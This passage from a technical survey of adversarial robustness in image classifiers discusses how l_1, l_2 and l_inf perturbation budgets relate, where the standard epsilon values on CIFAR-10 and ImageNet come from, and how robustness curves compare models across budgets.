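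Weak l_1 attacks also undermine adversarial training. Croce and Hein found that networks trained with ordinary l_1 PGD could learn to resist that attack while remaining vulnerable to others. They suspect this happens because the attack always changes a similar number of values, so training never covers the rest of the l_1 ball, but they have no final explanation. Training with l_1-APGD avoided this failure.

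### The l_2 ball inside the convex hull

A model that resists l_1 and l_inf attacks also has some protection against l_2 attacks, even without l_2 training. How much protection we can guarantee depends on what we know about the shape of the model's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes.

Suppose we know only that the classifier is right everywhere in the l_1 and l_inf balls. Then the guaranteed l_2 radius is the length of the shortest perturbation outside both. Croce and Hein's *Provable robustness* gives it as

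r_union = √( ε_inf² + (ε_1 − ε_inf)² / (d − 1) )

For the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the shortest perturbation outside both the l_1 and l_inf balls has an l_2 length of about 0.22, less than half the l_2 budget of 0.5. It changes one value by just over 8 steps of 1/255, which exceeds the l_inf budget, and every other value by about one step, which brings the l_1 length to just over the budget of 12.

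An affine classifier offers a stronger guarantee. It computes a score w·x + b, with one weight per pixel value, and picks a label by the sign of the score. Its decision boundary is flat, so if two perturbed images lie on the correct side, every weighted average of them does too. An affine classifier that withstands both l_1 and l_inf attacks therefore also withstands every weighted average of an l_1 perturbation and an l_inf perturbation. These averages form the convex hull of the two balls, which includes perturbations that lie in neither ball.

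The next step is to find the largest l_2 ball that fits inside the hull. Croce and Hein's proof does this by working through the faces of the hull. An equivalent but shorter method is to consider the affine classifiers that only just withstand both attacks, and find the one whose boundary is closest to the unaltered image in l_2 distance. If we scale the weights so that the unaltered image has a score of 1, the attacker has to bring the score down to 0.

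1. The l_inf attacker does the most damage by moving every value by ε_inf against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε_inf · ‖w‖_1, so the classifier holds if ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1/ε_inf.
2. The l_1 attacker does the most damage by spending everything on the value with the largest weight. This lowers the score by ε_1 · ‖w‖_inf, so no weight may exceed 1/ε_1.
3. The l_2 distance from the image to the boundary is 1/‖w‖_2. The closest boundary therefore belongs to the weights with the greatest l_2 length that still satisfy both conditions.
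4. For a given total, concentrating the weights makes the sum of their squares larger. The worst classifier therefore has as many weights as possible at the cap of 1/ε_1, one weight with whatever is left, and zeros elsewhere. Write ε_1/ε_inf = k + α, where k is a whole number and α is the fraction left over. Then k weights equal 1/ε_1 and one equals α/ε_1.
5. The squares of these weights add up to (k + α²)/ε_1², so the distance is

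r_hull = ε_1 / √(k + α²)

This is very close to √(ε_1 · ε_inf), the geometric mean of the two budgets. It doesn't depend on the size of the image, as long as the l_1 ball doesn't contain the l_inf ball.

For an l_1 budget of 12 and an l_inf budget of 8/255, the ratio is 382.5, so k = 382 and α = 0.5. The radius is 12/√382.25, or about 0.614. This exceeds the l_2 budget of 0.5, so an affine classifier that withstands the usual l_1 and l_inf attacks on CIFAR-10 needs no separate l_2 test. Croce and Hein later used the formula in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, which gives 0.6178 for the same budgets, apparently a small error that doesn't affect the conclusion.

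On ImageNet, the answer depends heavily on the l_1 budget. With an l_inf budget of 4/255, an l_1 budget of 255 gives a radius of 2.00, which matches the l_2 budget of 2 that Croce and Hein use there. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses the same l_inf and l_2 budgets but an l_1 budget of 75, which reduces the radius to about 1.08. With an l_1 budget of 40, it would be about 0.79. The l_2 test in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* therefore includes perturbations that its l_1 and l_inf tests would not cover, even for an affine classifier.

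The derivation assumes that the classifier withstands the attacks even when they push pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, which is slightly more than a test on valid images can show.

A more serious limitation is that deep networks are not affine. Many are piecewise affine, because they consist of linear layers and ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of images into many regions and behaves like a different affine classifier in each. Croce and Hein prove a version of the guarantee for these networks, but it measures l_1 and l_inf distances only as far as the nearest region edge or decision boundary. To get useful distances, they had to train small networks with an extra penalty that pushes both away from the training images. Even then, their CIFAR-10 budgets were only 2 for l_1, 0.1 for l_2 and 2/255 for l_inf.

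Across more than one region, the decision boundary can bend, so it may pass just outside both the l_1 and l_inf balls but enter the gap between them, where a short l_2 perturbation can reach it.

### Robustness to one type at the expense of another

The conditions on an affine classifier's weights conflict. Resisting l_inf attacks requires keeping the sum of the weights small, which favours a few strong features, whereas resisting l_1 attacks requires keeping the largest weight small, which favours many weak ones. Demontis and colleagues described this conflict for linear classifiers, and Tramèr and Boneh later showed that on some data no classifier, however complex, can resist both types of attack.

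Their data have two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, which are equally likely. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x_0 = y with probability p_0, and −y otherwise

x_1, …, x_d are independent normal variables with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d

Here α is a constant of the data, not the fraction in the hull formula. With α = 2 and 10,000 weak features, η is 0.02. Each weak feature is shifted towards the right label by only 0.02, and the noise is 50 times as large, so a single feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But the sign of their sum is right 97.7% of the time.

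An attacker with an l_inf budget of 2η, which is 0.04 here, can shift all the weak features by 0.04, so that they point to the wrong label, but can barely move the strong one. An attacker with an l_1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 or back, but would need a budget of 400 to shift all the weak features. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists the l_inf attack, and one that uses only the weak features resists the l_1 attack.

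The theorem is that no classifier can do well against both attacks. For any classifier, the average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least 50%, which is what it would get by always giving the same answer. After the l_inf attack, an input with the label +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. After the l_1 attack, an input with the label −1 has a strong feature that has flipped to +1 and weak features that still point to −1. These two kinds of input have exactly the same distribution, so the classifier can't distinguish them, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels reversed. The classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and stronger attacks within the budgets can only lower the total.

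Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. They prove a similar result for l_inf attacks combined with small rotations and shifts. In one setting, with shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

The theorem shows that a conflict is possible but doesn't establish that photographs contain one. Tramèr and Boneh stress that their data are much simpler than real data. The result also depends on the budgets, which are just large enough to reverse each kind of feature. In another of their results, on the same kind of data, the l_inf budget is a quarter smaller and the l_1 budget is 3 instead of 2. A suitable classifier then gets at least 65% of inputs right when the attacker can choose either attack for each input.

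To measure the conflict in practice, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an l_inf budget of 4/255 and an l_1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. The network trained only on l_inf attacks reached 71.0% accuracy against them, and the one trained only on l_1 attacks reached 66.2% against those. A network trained on whichever attack was worse for each image reached 65.7% against l_inf and 62.5% against l_1. These drops of 5.3 and 3.7 points are far smaller than the theorem's worst case. The l_1-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy under l_inf attack, so robustness to one type does not always ruin robustness to the other, but the l_inf-trained network kept only 16.4% under l_1 attack.

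The networks trained on both attacks classified all their training images correctly, even under attack. They therefore had enough capacity to resist both attacks on those images, and the loss of accuracy appeared only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they did not learn features that resist both attacks.

Training on all three norms lowered accuracy much more on handwritten digits, where the budgets were 0.3 for l_inf, 2 for l_2 and 10 for l_1. Networks trained on a single norm reached 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% accuracy against that norm, while the best network trained on all three reached 71.7%, 56.0% and 62.6%. Part of the reason is a shortcut that works only against l_inf attacks. Most pixels in these images are black, and an l_inf attack can raise them to 0.3 at most, so the networks learned to filter out values below 0.3, which removes most of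 the l_inf perturbation. An l_1 or l_2 attack can raise a few pixels well past 0.3, but gradient attacks miss these changes because the gradient through the filters is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold. The l_inf-trained network kept 66.9% accuracy under SLIDE but only 15.0% under an attack that uses no gradients. The attacks used in training failed in the same way, so the jointly trained networks looked more robust during training than they were. The drop on digits therefore reflects a failure of the training method and possibly also a conflict between norms.

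### Mixed attacks and training on two norms

Tramèr and Boneh also consider an attacker who splits the budget, for example by using two thirds of the l_inf budget and one third of the l_1 budget on the same image. The set of these mixtures is the convex hull from the previous calculation. They prove that for a linear classifier, mixing gives the attacker no advantage over choosing the better of the two attacks for each image.

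Their artificial data show that the guarantee doesn't extend to all non-linear classifiers. With an l_inf budget of 1.5η and an l_1 budget of 3, the classifier that is right at least 65% of the time uses only the sign of the strong feature, which limits the damage from any change to that feature. A mixed attacker can use a third of the l_1 budget to set the strong feature to 0 and two thirds of the l_inf budget to shift the mean of every weak feature to 0. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can beat 50%. Withstanding every perturbation in the two balls therefore doesn't imply withstanding every perturbation in their hull.

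Real networks come closer to the affine case. Tramèr and Boneh tested mixtures of l_inf and l_1 attacks on their jointly trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker could choose either attack for each image and 58.0% against mixtures, which they interpreted as agreement with the linear theory. The difference is 31 of 1,000 test images. On those images, either the separate attacks missed a perturbation that existed or the network's boundary bends into the hull. Mixing l_inf attacks with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy far more, from 83.8% to 62.6% on the digits.

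Croce and Hein tested the hull formula more directly by fine-tuning copies of an l_inf-trained CIFAR-10 network with different pairs of l_1 and l_inf budgets. All pairs had a geometric mean of about 0.62, so the hull formula predicts nearly the same l_2 robustness for every copy, while the union formula predicts radii from about 0.13 to 0.43. The measured l_2 robustness was similar for all copies, as the hull formula predicts. This is good evidence that the formula works as a rule of thumb for adversarially trained networks. However, the experiment covers only one small architecture and one dataset, and it relies on an attack that may miss the shortest perturbations.

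Their training method, built on this idea, attacks each batch of images in either the l_1 or the l_inf norm, more often the one where the network is currently making more errors. It never uses an l_2 attack. After three passes through the data, a large network previously trained on l_inf attacks reached 78.2% accuracy under l_2 attack, compared with 81.7% for a network of the same design trained specifically on l_2. The conflict between l_1 and l_inf remained, with the network's l_1 accuracy rising from 8.1% to 58.3% while its l_inf accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

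## Where the standard epsilon values come from

On CIFAR-10, most researchers now use budgets of 8/255 for l_inf, 0.5 for l_2 and 12 for l_1. On ImageNet, most use 4/255 for l_inf, but published l_2 budgets include 2 and 3, and l_1 budgets range from 40 to 255. A model can look fairly robust under one of these budgets and almost completely vulnerable under another, so the reasons for choosing them matter.

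### The l_inf values

The earliest argument for an l_inf budget came from the precision of digital images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al.) pointed out that an image with 8 bits per colour value can't record differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should ignore them. Its best-known example, a panda that a network classified as a gibbon, used a budget of 0.007, about one 8-bit step on the network's input scale.

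On smaller images, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used values far larger than one brightness step, 0.25 for handwritten digits and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images had been preprocessed, so 0.1 is not directly comparable with 8/255. Mądry and colleagues later used 0.3 for digits and 8 brightness steps (8/255) for CIFAR-10, and these became the usual values. The precision argument can't justify these values, because any ordinary image file records changes of 8 steps or more.

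When Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, they adopted an epsilon of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. Their premise that perturbations of this size leave the true label unchanged is less certain for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. Telling a maple from an oak takes finer detail than telling a frog from a truck, so an epsilon that preserves the labels in CIFAR-10 may not preserve them in CIFAR-100.

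### The l_2 and l_1 values on CIFAR-10

The l_2 budget of 0.5 was already a convention when RobustBench fixed it for its CIFAR leaderboards. In 2021, Croce and Hein simply called 0.5 and 8/255 standard, but they took the l_1 budget of 12 from a 2020 paper by Maini and colleagues on training against several norms.

RobustBench has no l_1 leaderboard and so sets no l_1 budget, which left papers more room to choose different values. Tramèr and Boneh used 2000/255, or about 7.8, a year before Maini and colleagues used 12. The two values caused at least one mix-up. Madaan and colleagues reported 55.0% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 2000/255, but when Croce and Hein asked them about it, they learned that the budget was actually 12. The printed budget made the model look less robust than it was, since under AutoAttack it kept 60.6% accuracy at a budget of 8 and 51.9% at 12.

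Other models in the same comparison lost about 5 to 20 percentage points when the l_1 budget rose from 8 to 12. Croce and Hein's own l_1-trained network fell from 70.6% to 60.3%, and an l_2-trained network from Engstrom and colleagues fell from 44.2% to 26.9%.

### Three l_1 budgets for ImageNet

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* calls its budgets of 4/255 (l_inf), 2.0 (l_2) and 75 (l_1) "standard choices in robustness benchmarks" and cites two works for them. RobustBench supports only the l_inf value. The other two values come from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, in which Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks on l_inf attacks and used l_2 and l_1 attacks to test how well the robustness carried over. Their description of the evaluation lists the three budgets without deriving them.

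| Source | Images | l_inf | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | – | 7.8 |
| Croce and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | – |
| Croce and Hein, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| *Adversarial Frontiers* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Croce and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | – | – |
| Croce and Hein, 2022 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 2 | 255 |
| Singh and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | 2 | 75 |
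| *A Guide to Robust Generalization* | six smaller datasets | 4/255 | 2 | 75 |
| *Adversarial Frontiers* | ImageNet | 4/255 | 3 | 40 |

Croce and Hein, two of the three researchers behind the value of 75, had used 255 a year earlier in their 2022 paper on robustness to several norms, where they call it "our choice". Together with 4/255, it matches their l_2 budget of 2 under the convex-hull formula. They explain that they chose the l_2 budget of 2 because the robust accuracy of existing models was still "in a reasonable range of 40%" at that value.

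The two papers had different purposes, which may explain the change from 255 to 75. In the 2022 paper, networks fine-tuned on a mix of l_1 and l_inf attacks reached between 24.0% and 28.4% accuracy at an l_1 budget of 255. Before that fine-tuning, four networks trained only on l_inf attacks scored between 0.0% and 3.1%, which is too low to show much about which of them is better. At a budget of 75, the l_inf-trained networks in Singh and colleagues' comparison scored between 3.8% and 33.1%, a wide enough spread to compare designs. Singh and colleagues don't give this as their reason, but it fits their aim of measuring robustness to attacks not used in training.

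*Adversarial Frontiers* also describes its ImageNet budgets of 40 and 3.0 as standard reference values, although they differ from those in the other two papers. Engstrom and colleagues had, however, already trained a widely used ImageNet network with an l_2 budget of 3.

The choice of budget has a large effect on the scores. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on l_inf attacks. Its accuracy was 22.7% at an l_1 budget of 75 in Singh and colleagues' test and 2.7% at 255 in Croce and Hein's. Its clean accuracy and its accuracy under l_inf and l_2 attacks differed by less than one point between the two papers, so the l_1 budget almost certainly explains the gap. All three sizes of the Debenedetti group's networks scored between 46% and 50% at an l_2 budget of 2, while *Adversarial Frontiers* measured 27.5% for one of the group's networks at 3.

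Readers therefore need to know the budget to judge whether 20% is a good l_1 robust accuracy on ImageNet. For an l_inf-trained transformer, that result would be ordinary at a budget of 75 and remarkable at 255.

### Four reasons for choosing a budget

Researchers give several reasons for a budget, often without separating them, and each needs a different kind of support.

**The true label survives.** This is an empirical claim about images and the people who label them. It is the most important of the four because robust accuracy counts every departure from the original label as an error. If a perturbation turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, robust accuracy still counts "cat" as correct and "dog" as wrong.

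**The change is hard to see.** This is also an empirical claim, and a stricter one, because a change that nobody can see can't alter what people take the picture to show, whereas many visible changes leave the subject clear. Whether a change is visible also depends on the screen, the viewing distance and the picture, since a faint pattern stands out more on a clear sky than on gravel. Croce and colleagues regard norm-bounded attacks as imperceptible, in contrast to common corruptions. Singh and colleagues suggest that changes larger than 4/255 might still be imperceptible on ImageNet, in which case invisibility can't be the reason for stopping at 4/255.

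It is hard to defend l_1 attacks as invisible, because anyone who looks closely can see a few black pixels that have turned white. Croce and Hein argue instead that an l_1 attack should not change the decision because it leaves most of the image unmodified. At a budget of 12, the attack typically changes about 25 of 3,072 values, or 0.8%. On ImageNet, a budget of 75 changes about 150 of 150,528 values, or 0.1%. The argument is plausible for photographs of large objects, but weaker where a few pixels carry the meaning, as with a decimal point in a scanned number or a small lesion in a medical image.

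A standard epsilon keeps results comparable, though any fixed value would do this if everyone used it. On CIFAR-10, for example, a reader can compare a score at 8/255 from 2020 with one from 2024. The ImageNet l_1 budgets lack even this justification, since three groups of papers use three different values.

A budget can be chosen so that the test is neither trivial nor hopeless, which was Croce and Hein's reason for an l_2 budget of 2. The accuracy at a given budget is a measurement, but preferring scores in the middle of the range is a choice about what makes a benchmark useful. The budget that produces such scores also depends on the models available at the time. The best l_2 entry among Croce and colleagues' downloadable CIFAR-10 models has 95.54% clean accuracy and 84.97% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5, so that test leaves much less room for improvement than it once did. Raising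 the budget would make the test harder again, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

On ImageNet, this consideration can favour a smaller l_inf budget. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their networks for a budget of 8/255, and the best reached 33.2% robust accuracy, compared with 19.7% for an older ResNet-50 trained for the same budget. At 4/255, the best networks in their study exceeded 56%. Models can achieve some robustness at either budget, but fewer score near zero at the smaller one.

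### How far the budgets are from erasing an image

A sensible l_inf budget must be below 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can move every pixel value to 0.5 and turn any picture into the same uniform grey, on which no classifier can do better than guessing.

For the other two norms, the distance to grey depends on the picture. Suppose its d values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average squared distance from 0.5 is then 1/12 and the average distance is 1/4, so the grey image lies at

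l_2 distance √(d/12) and l_1 distance d/4

For CIFAR-10, these distances are 16 in l_2 and 768 in l_1. The usual budgets of 8/255 in l_inf, 0.5 in l_2 and 12 in l_1 are about 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64 of the distance to grey. For ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, the distances are 112 in l_2 and 37,632 in l_1. An l_inf budget of 4/255 is about 1/32 of the distance to grey and an l_2 budget of 2 is 1/56, while the l_1 budgets of 40, 75 and 255 are roughly 1/940, 1/500 and 1/150.

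Every standard budget for photographs is therefore well below the point where all information disappears. The l_inf budget of 0.3 for handwritten digits is much closer, at three fifths of the way. Even a budget well below that point may let an attacker change what a picture shows, because the nearest picture of something else may be much closer than grey.

### Evidence on labels and visibility

Studies with human participants can test the first two justifications directly. For *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), Sharif, Bauer and Reiter ran online user studies that asked people what altered CIFAR-10 and MNIST images showed. The alterations stayed within norm thresholds from earlier papers, yet participants often labeled an altered image differently from its original. Closeness in a norm therefore did not ensure that two images looked alike,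 let alone that the difference was invisible.

This is strong evidence against treating a norm as a measure of human perception. It is weaker evidence about any particular budget in use today, because the thresholds came from the literature before 2018. The l_1 budget of 12 and the ImageNet values of 40, 75 and 255 all need separate tests.

An ordinary attack looks for a small change that alters the model's answer but not the true class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues instead looked for small changes that altered the true class, according to human labellers, but not the model's answer. They found such changes for handwritten-digit classifiers within budgets for which those classifiers were robust, in some cases provably so.

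A certificate can't protect against this failure, because it guarantees the same label throughout the ball, even for images that show a different digit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues also found that defences against ordinary attacks made models more vulnerable to these changes. Adversarial training gives every perturbed image its original label, so a budget that is too large teaches the network to ignore differences that matter to people.

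Handwritten digits are an easy case for such an attack because a short stroke can turn one digit into another and the usual l_inf budget is large. The result disproves the claim that a standard budget always preserves the label, but it doesn't show how often photographs change class at 8/255.

For CIFAR-10, the most relevant evidence comes from Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained networks of many sizes to measure how robustness grows with computation, and their fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. To understand this limit, they ran a small human evaluation on the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, and attributed the remaining errors to attacked images that no longer matched their original labels.

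That network ranks first among the CIFAR-10 l_inf models in Croce and colleagues' collection, with 73.71% robust accuracy, about 16 points below the estimated human accuracy of 90%. The network failed on the other 26.3% of the test images, including those it misclassified before any attack. If people correctly classify every image that the network gets right under attack, all their errors fall within that 26.3%, and they fail on nearly two in five of those images.

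The comparison favours people because AutoAttack searched for perturbations that would fool this network, and nobody did the same for the human participants, who saw the network's perturbations. Robust accuracy requires the right answer for every change within the budget, so human robust accuracy could be well below 90%. Some errors may also come from CIFAR-10 pictures that are hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels even without an attack, and the exact figure is quite uncertain because the evaluation was small.

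Even so, if about one image in ten no longer shows its original class after an attack at 8/255, the realistic maximum score is near 90%, and the best network is closer to that maximum than a comparison with 100% suggests. The estimate also contradicts the premise that the label stays the same for every ordinary input, though it remains plausible that most CIFAR-10 images keep their labels at this budget.

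A more complete test would vary the budget and the norm, include unaltered images as a baseline, and use attacks designed to change the true class. It would also need separate results for each dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* applies the same three budgets to all six of its datasets, including the aircraft variants, whose labels depend on fine detail.

### Image resolution and a fixed epsilon

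The number of pixels changes what a budget allows, and the effect differs between norms. Take a perturbation of a small image and enlarge both by a factor of s in each direction, copying each pixel into a block of s by s pixels. The picture and the perturbation look the same as before, only bigger. Each changed value now appears s² times, so

- the l_inf length stays the same
- the l_2 length grows by a factor of s
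- the l_1 length grows by a factor of s²

Enlarging an image from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies each side by 7. A CIFAR-10 perturbation that just fits the l_inf, l_2 and l_1 budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12 would need budgets of 8/255, 3.5 and 588 after enlargement. All the ImageNet budgets are lower. At 32 by 32 pixels, the ImageNet l_2 budget of 2 corresponds to 0.29, and the l_1 budgets of 40, 75 and 255 correspond to 0.8, 1.5 and 5.2. By this measure, even the largest ImageNet l_1 budget is less than half the usual one for CIFAR-10.

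The same calculation can be made for the modest changes of resolution that occur within ImageNet testing. The following table shows how far an attacker could change every value at once if the budget were spread evenly, in brightness steps of 1/255:

| | l_inf | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 4/255 | 2 | 75 |
| Change per value at 224 × 224 | 4 steps | 1.31 steps | 0.13 steps |
| Change per value at 288 × 288 | 4 steps | 1.02 steps | 0.08 steps |
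| Budget at 288 × 288 for the same change per value as at 224 × 224 | 4/255 | 2.57 | 124 |

With a fixed budget, higher resolution helps an l_inf attacker, who can change more values and still move each one by 4 steps. An l_2 or l_1 attacker has to spread the same total over more values.

Singh and colleagues point out that raising the l_2 and l_1 budgets in proportion has a side effect. A larger l_2 budget also lets the attacker make bigger changes to individual pixels, or change more of them by the maximum amount. At a budget of 2, an attacker can change four values from 0 to 1, because the squared changes add up to 4, the square of the budget. At 2.57, the attacker can change six. The enlargement argument assumes that changes come in blocks, but an attacker at high resolution can change pixels individually, so no conversion keeps every kind of l_2 or l_1 attack equally strong.

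Singh and colleagues measured the effect for l_inf attacks. They trained networks on images of 224 by 224 pixels and tested them at other resolutions without further training. One of their large convolutional networks gave these results:

| Test resolution | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 × 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 29.5% |
| 224 × 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
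| 256 × 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% |
| 288 × 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 29.8% |
| 320 × 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27.9% |

Robust accuracy rose with resolution up to 256 pixels, because the added detail helped the network more than the extra pixel values helped the attacker. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy began to fall at a lower resolution, and at 288 pixels it was already below its value at 224. For l_2 attacks, the researchers increased the budget in proportion to the image's side length and found only marginal gains from higher resolution.

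Croce and colleagues had to settle this question for RobustBench, because ImageNet models differ in how they resize and crop their inputs. They keep 4/255 for every model and treat resolution as a design choice, like the architecture, because an l_inf budget limits each value independently. This rule is simple, but it lets a developer gain a place on the leaderboard by resizing the test images. The network in the table gained 1.2 points at 256 pixels, and one of Singh and colleagues' smaller designs gained 2.2 points at 288. The six highest-ranked ImageNet models in RobustBench are within 1.5 points of each other.

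### Pixel scale

Changing the pixel scale multiplies all three norms by the same factor. Many networks take inputs between −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, which doubles every difference. A perturbation with lengths of 4/255, 2 and 75 on the usual scale has lengths of 8/255, 4 and 150 on the wider one. If a tester enters the usual budgets without converting them, the attacks have half the intended strength, equivalent to 2/255, 1 and 37.5 on the usual scale, and the model looks more robust than it is.

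Budgets need more careful conversion for networks that divide each colour channel by its standard deviation. ImageNet's three standard deviations are all close to 0.225 on the 0 to 1 scale, so a budget of 4/255 applied after this step allows a change of only about 0.9 brightness steps in the original picture. The l_2 budget of 2 shrinks to about 0.45 and the l_1 budget of 75 to about 17. The channels' standard deviations differ slightly, so no single conversion factor is exact, and an l_inf limit that is equal for red, green and blue before the division becomes slightly unequal after it.

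## One budget or the whole robustness curve

A test at 8/255 counts the images on which an attack succeeds within that budget. It does not distinguish an image that fails at 1/255 from one that fails at 7/255, or one that fails at 9/255 from one that survives at 20/255. Testers can get this information by measuring the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each image.

### From smallest perturbations to a curve

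Let d(x) be the length of that smallest perturbation in a chosen norm, with d(x) = 0 for an image that the model misclassifies unaltered. The robustness curve gives robust accuracy at every budget:

ρ(ε) = the share of test images with d(x) > ε

A robustness curve plots accuracy against the perturbation budget. It starts at clean accuracy and never rises as the budget grows. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed it in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* as a replacement for measurements at a single budget. They plotted error rate instead of accuracy, so their curves rise, but the information is the same.

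A minimum-norm attack estimates d(x) by searching for the smallest change that causes an error. Szegedy and colleagues' original search and FAB both work this way. Newer versions adjust the permitted radius as they run. *Adversarial Frontiers* introduces an attack, based on Auto-PGD, that first uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. When a step causes an error, the attack shrinks the radius towards the best perturbation so far; otherwise, it enlarges it.

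One distance per image is enough to draw the whole curve. Suppose that two models, A and B, have these l_inf distances on five images, in steps of 1/255:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Model B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 27 |

To get the accuracy at any budget, count the distances that exceed it:

| Budget | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 20/255 |
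|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 100% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

An attack designed for a fixed budget can also produce a curve, but it needs more runs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes running the attack once for each budget, or using a binary search to find the smallest budget at which it succeeds on each image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used the binary search. If the smallest budget lies between 0 and 32/255, halving the range five times locates it to within 1/255.

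An attack may miss the smallest perturbation, so the measured distances are upper bounds and the measured curve lies at or above the true one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the plot until accuracy reaches 0%. A curve that levels off above zero at very large budgets usually means the attack is failing.

### Curves that cross

If one model's curve lies above another's everywhere, the models rank in the same order at every budget. The curves of models A and B cross, so their order depends on the budget. B leads on clean images, A leads at 8/255 and B leads again at 12/255. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves that the order can change arbitrarily often. For any two disjoint finite sets of budgets, it constructs data and two classifiers such that one is better at every budget in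 the first set and the other is better at every budget in the second.

They also found crossings among real networks. These are the robust accuracies of four small CIFAR-10 networks that different methods had trained for robustness:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
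| Margin penalty for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255, and papers on CIFAR-10 use budgets throughout this range. Yet Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported a single budget.

A single budget also lets a training method score well by moving the decision boundary just beyond the tested distance from each image, with little protection further out. Risse and colleagues found that the robustness curve changed slope at about 0.1 for networks trained at an l_inf budget of 0.1 on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They consider this a possible sign of overfitting to the budget.

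*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) suggests that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy may be a case of two robustness curves crossing. An ordinary classifier is more accurate at a budget of 0, and an adversarially trained one is more accurate at 8/255.

### Thirty models and four norms

*Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) contains the largest test of rank changes among these studies. It evaluates 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each in the l_0, l_1, l_2 and l_inf norms.

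No single minimum-norm attack finds the smallest perturbation on every image, so the evaluation combined seven attacks, some limited to certain norms. It added random restarts and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong labels. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. The smallest distance that any run found for an image was the best available estimate of the true minimum.

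Running everything takes too many queries for routine use, so the researchers used a greedy procedure to build smaller ensembles. At each step, the procedure gave more queries to the run that most reduced the gap to the best estimates per added query, and it stopped at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The researchers used 17 models to build the ensembles and the other 13 to test them. Performance on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

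The researchers measured performance with the attack optimality index from *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which equals 100% if an attack matches the best known distance on every image. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles equalled or beat AutoAttack on this index for all 13 test models under l_1, 12 under l_2 and 10 under l_inf. AutoAttack returns no distances, so the researchers ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Many of the differences are small enough for this to matter, such as 99.63% against 99.46% for one model under l_inf.

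The rank changes do not depend on the new ensembles, because they also appeared when the researchers ranked the models by accuracy under AutoAttack at different budgets. Under l_2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places across the budgets tested. Under l_inf, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

These counts depend on the width of the budget range. Near a budget of 0, the ranking is almost the same as by clean accuracy. At very large budgets, most models are close to 0% accuracy, so a few images can move a model several places. The counts show that a rank should be reported with its budget, but they do not measure how often two models change places within the range that matters for a given use.

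### The area under the curve

A curve does not rank models by itself, so several groups have reduced it to the area underneath. The area has a simple meaning. In the example with five images, an image with a distance of 9 adds one fifth to the height of the curve from 0 to 9, and so adds 9/5 to the area. Adding up all the images gives

area under the curve = average of d(x) over the test images

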